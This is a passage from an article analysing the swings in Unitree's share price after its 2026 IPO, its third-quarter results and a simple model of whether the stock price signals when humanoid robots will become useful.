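| 15 October, lowest point | 404.03 yuan | 163 billion yuan |
| 19 October, close | 495.92 yuan | 201 billion yuan |
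| 23 October, afternoon | 624 yuan | 252 billion yuan |
| 10 November, close | 761.01 yuan | 308 billion yuan |
| 23 November, close | 708 yuan | 286 billion yuan |

*Unitree's post-IPO stock pullback tests how investors value humanoid robot pioneer commercialization* (Zhang, 2026) quotes experts who attributed the early decline to changing expectations rather than any material change in the business. Even at its lowest, the price was 2.7 times the offer price and above Nomura's target.

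The shares recovered as abruptly as they had fallen. On 19 October they rose 16.15%, at that point their largest daily gain since the debut (Zhang, 2026, *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan*). Four days later they rose by the 20% daily limit (金融界, 2026, *宇树科技20CM涨停，市值重返2500亿*).

The speed of the rise triggered a formal warning from Unitree. On 26 October the company announced that its shares had outpaced the market by more than 30 percentage points in three trading days, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). It added that physical AI was still difficult to move out of the laboratory because of problems with perception, control, data and the integration of hardware and software. It also warned that slower commercial use than expected could hurt its earnings growth and lower its valuation. Unitree had given the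 same warning in March, but without explicitly mentioning its share price.

At the time of the warning in October, the shares traded at 465 times the past year's earnings, down from about 877 times in late August, even though the price had risen. The ratio fell mainly because the past year's earnings no longer included a charge for employee shares from June 2025.

Two days later Unitree published its third-quarter results:

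| | Third quarter of 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 665 million yuan | up 70% |
| Net profit | 112.7 million yuan | down 17% |
| Research and development | 127 million yuan | up 250% |

Profit fell by about 23 million yuan, while research spending rose by about 91 million. Without that extra spending, profit would have grown. Unitree said the money went mainly on foundation models for embodied AI and computing, as well as a larger research team and new products. The spending makes sense for a company whose founder says its robots' AI is keeping them out of ordinary jobs, but investors can't yet tell whether it will work.

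Unitree's revenue growth has been uneven. It was 68% in the first quarter and 49% in the first half, which implies about 39% in the second quarter. Growth recovered to 70% in the third quarter, though revenue in yuan was slightly lower than in the second.

Excluding one-off items, profit for the first nine months fell by 18.8%, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Stock Extends Rebound, Briefly Touching 809 Yuan* (2026). The reported 270% rise is misleading because the charge for employee shares had lowered the 2025 figure.

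The weaker profit did little lasting harm to the shares. They were down 4.3% at lunchtime on 29 October but had passed 800 yuan less than two weeks later. Gasgoo attributes the rebound partly to a rally in all humanoid companies and partly to outside news, including a paper from Apple's research team, which had tested its control system on a Unitree G1. The robot had an average success rate of 91% over 360 tests in six unfamiliar places. That is encouraging evidence about generalisation, but tests chosen by researchers are easier than doing whatever a household asks.

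On 23 November the shares rose by the 20% limit again and closed at 708 yuan. Zhang mentions the recent remarks by Musk and Wang, but the rise had more immediate causes. That day four government departments published a plan that encourages service robots in elderly care. The day before, regulators trying to stop the sell-off had announced easier rules for buying shares with borrowed money. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Zhang that short-term speculation was also partly responsible.

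### Can a share price date a breakthrough?

It is tempting to read 845 yuan as a vote for Wang's fast case of two to three years, but the price fits his slow case too. Suppose that Unitree would be worth V billion yuan after a breakthrough and 60 billion without one, roughly its value at the offer price. If investors want a return of 10% a year, then

value today = q × V / 1.1ᵀ + (1 − q) × 60

Here q is the chance that the breakthrough happens and T is the number of years until it does. Each row of this table gives a value today of 342 billion yuan, the value at the first close:

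| Value after a breakthrough | Years to wait | Chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 billion yuan | 2 | 37% |
| 1,000 billion yuan | 5 | 50% |
| 1,000 billion yuan | 10 | 87% |
| 2,000 billion yuan | 10 | 40% |

The numbers are invented, but real investors face the same problem. One who expects useful robots in 2028 and another who expects them in 2036 could pay the same price for the shares. A buyer who accepted everything in Wang's keynote, including his forecast, could therefore still have thought the shares worth their first-day close of 845 yuan, if they expected the eventual market to be large enough.

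A change in price can be more informative than its level. In this example, delaying the breakthrough from two years away to four would reduce the company's value by about 15%, and delaying it to five would reduce it by about 22%. Thursday's 18.7% fall is between the two, which is consistent with investors having taken the slow case seriously, but equally consistent with people taking profits.

The share price also depends on which company would benefit from the breakthrough. If AgiBot or Figure built the first robot to pass the 80% test, Unitree's shares might fall. Or Unitree might do very well by selling robot bodies to whichever company had the best AI.

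The share price may become a better guide after August 2027, when many early investors will be free to sell. Some of them know the company well, so their decisions would be more informative than those of people who entered the lottery for shares. A bet would be more useful than any share price for estimating when a robot will pass the 80% test. For example, people could trade a contract that paid 100 yuan if an independent referee confirmed by the end of 2028 that a robot had passed. A price of 30 yuan would mean that traders put the chance at roughly 30%.
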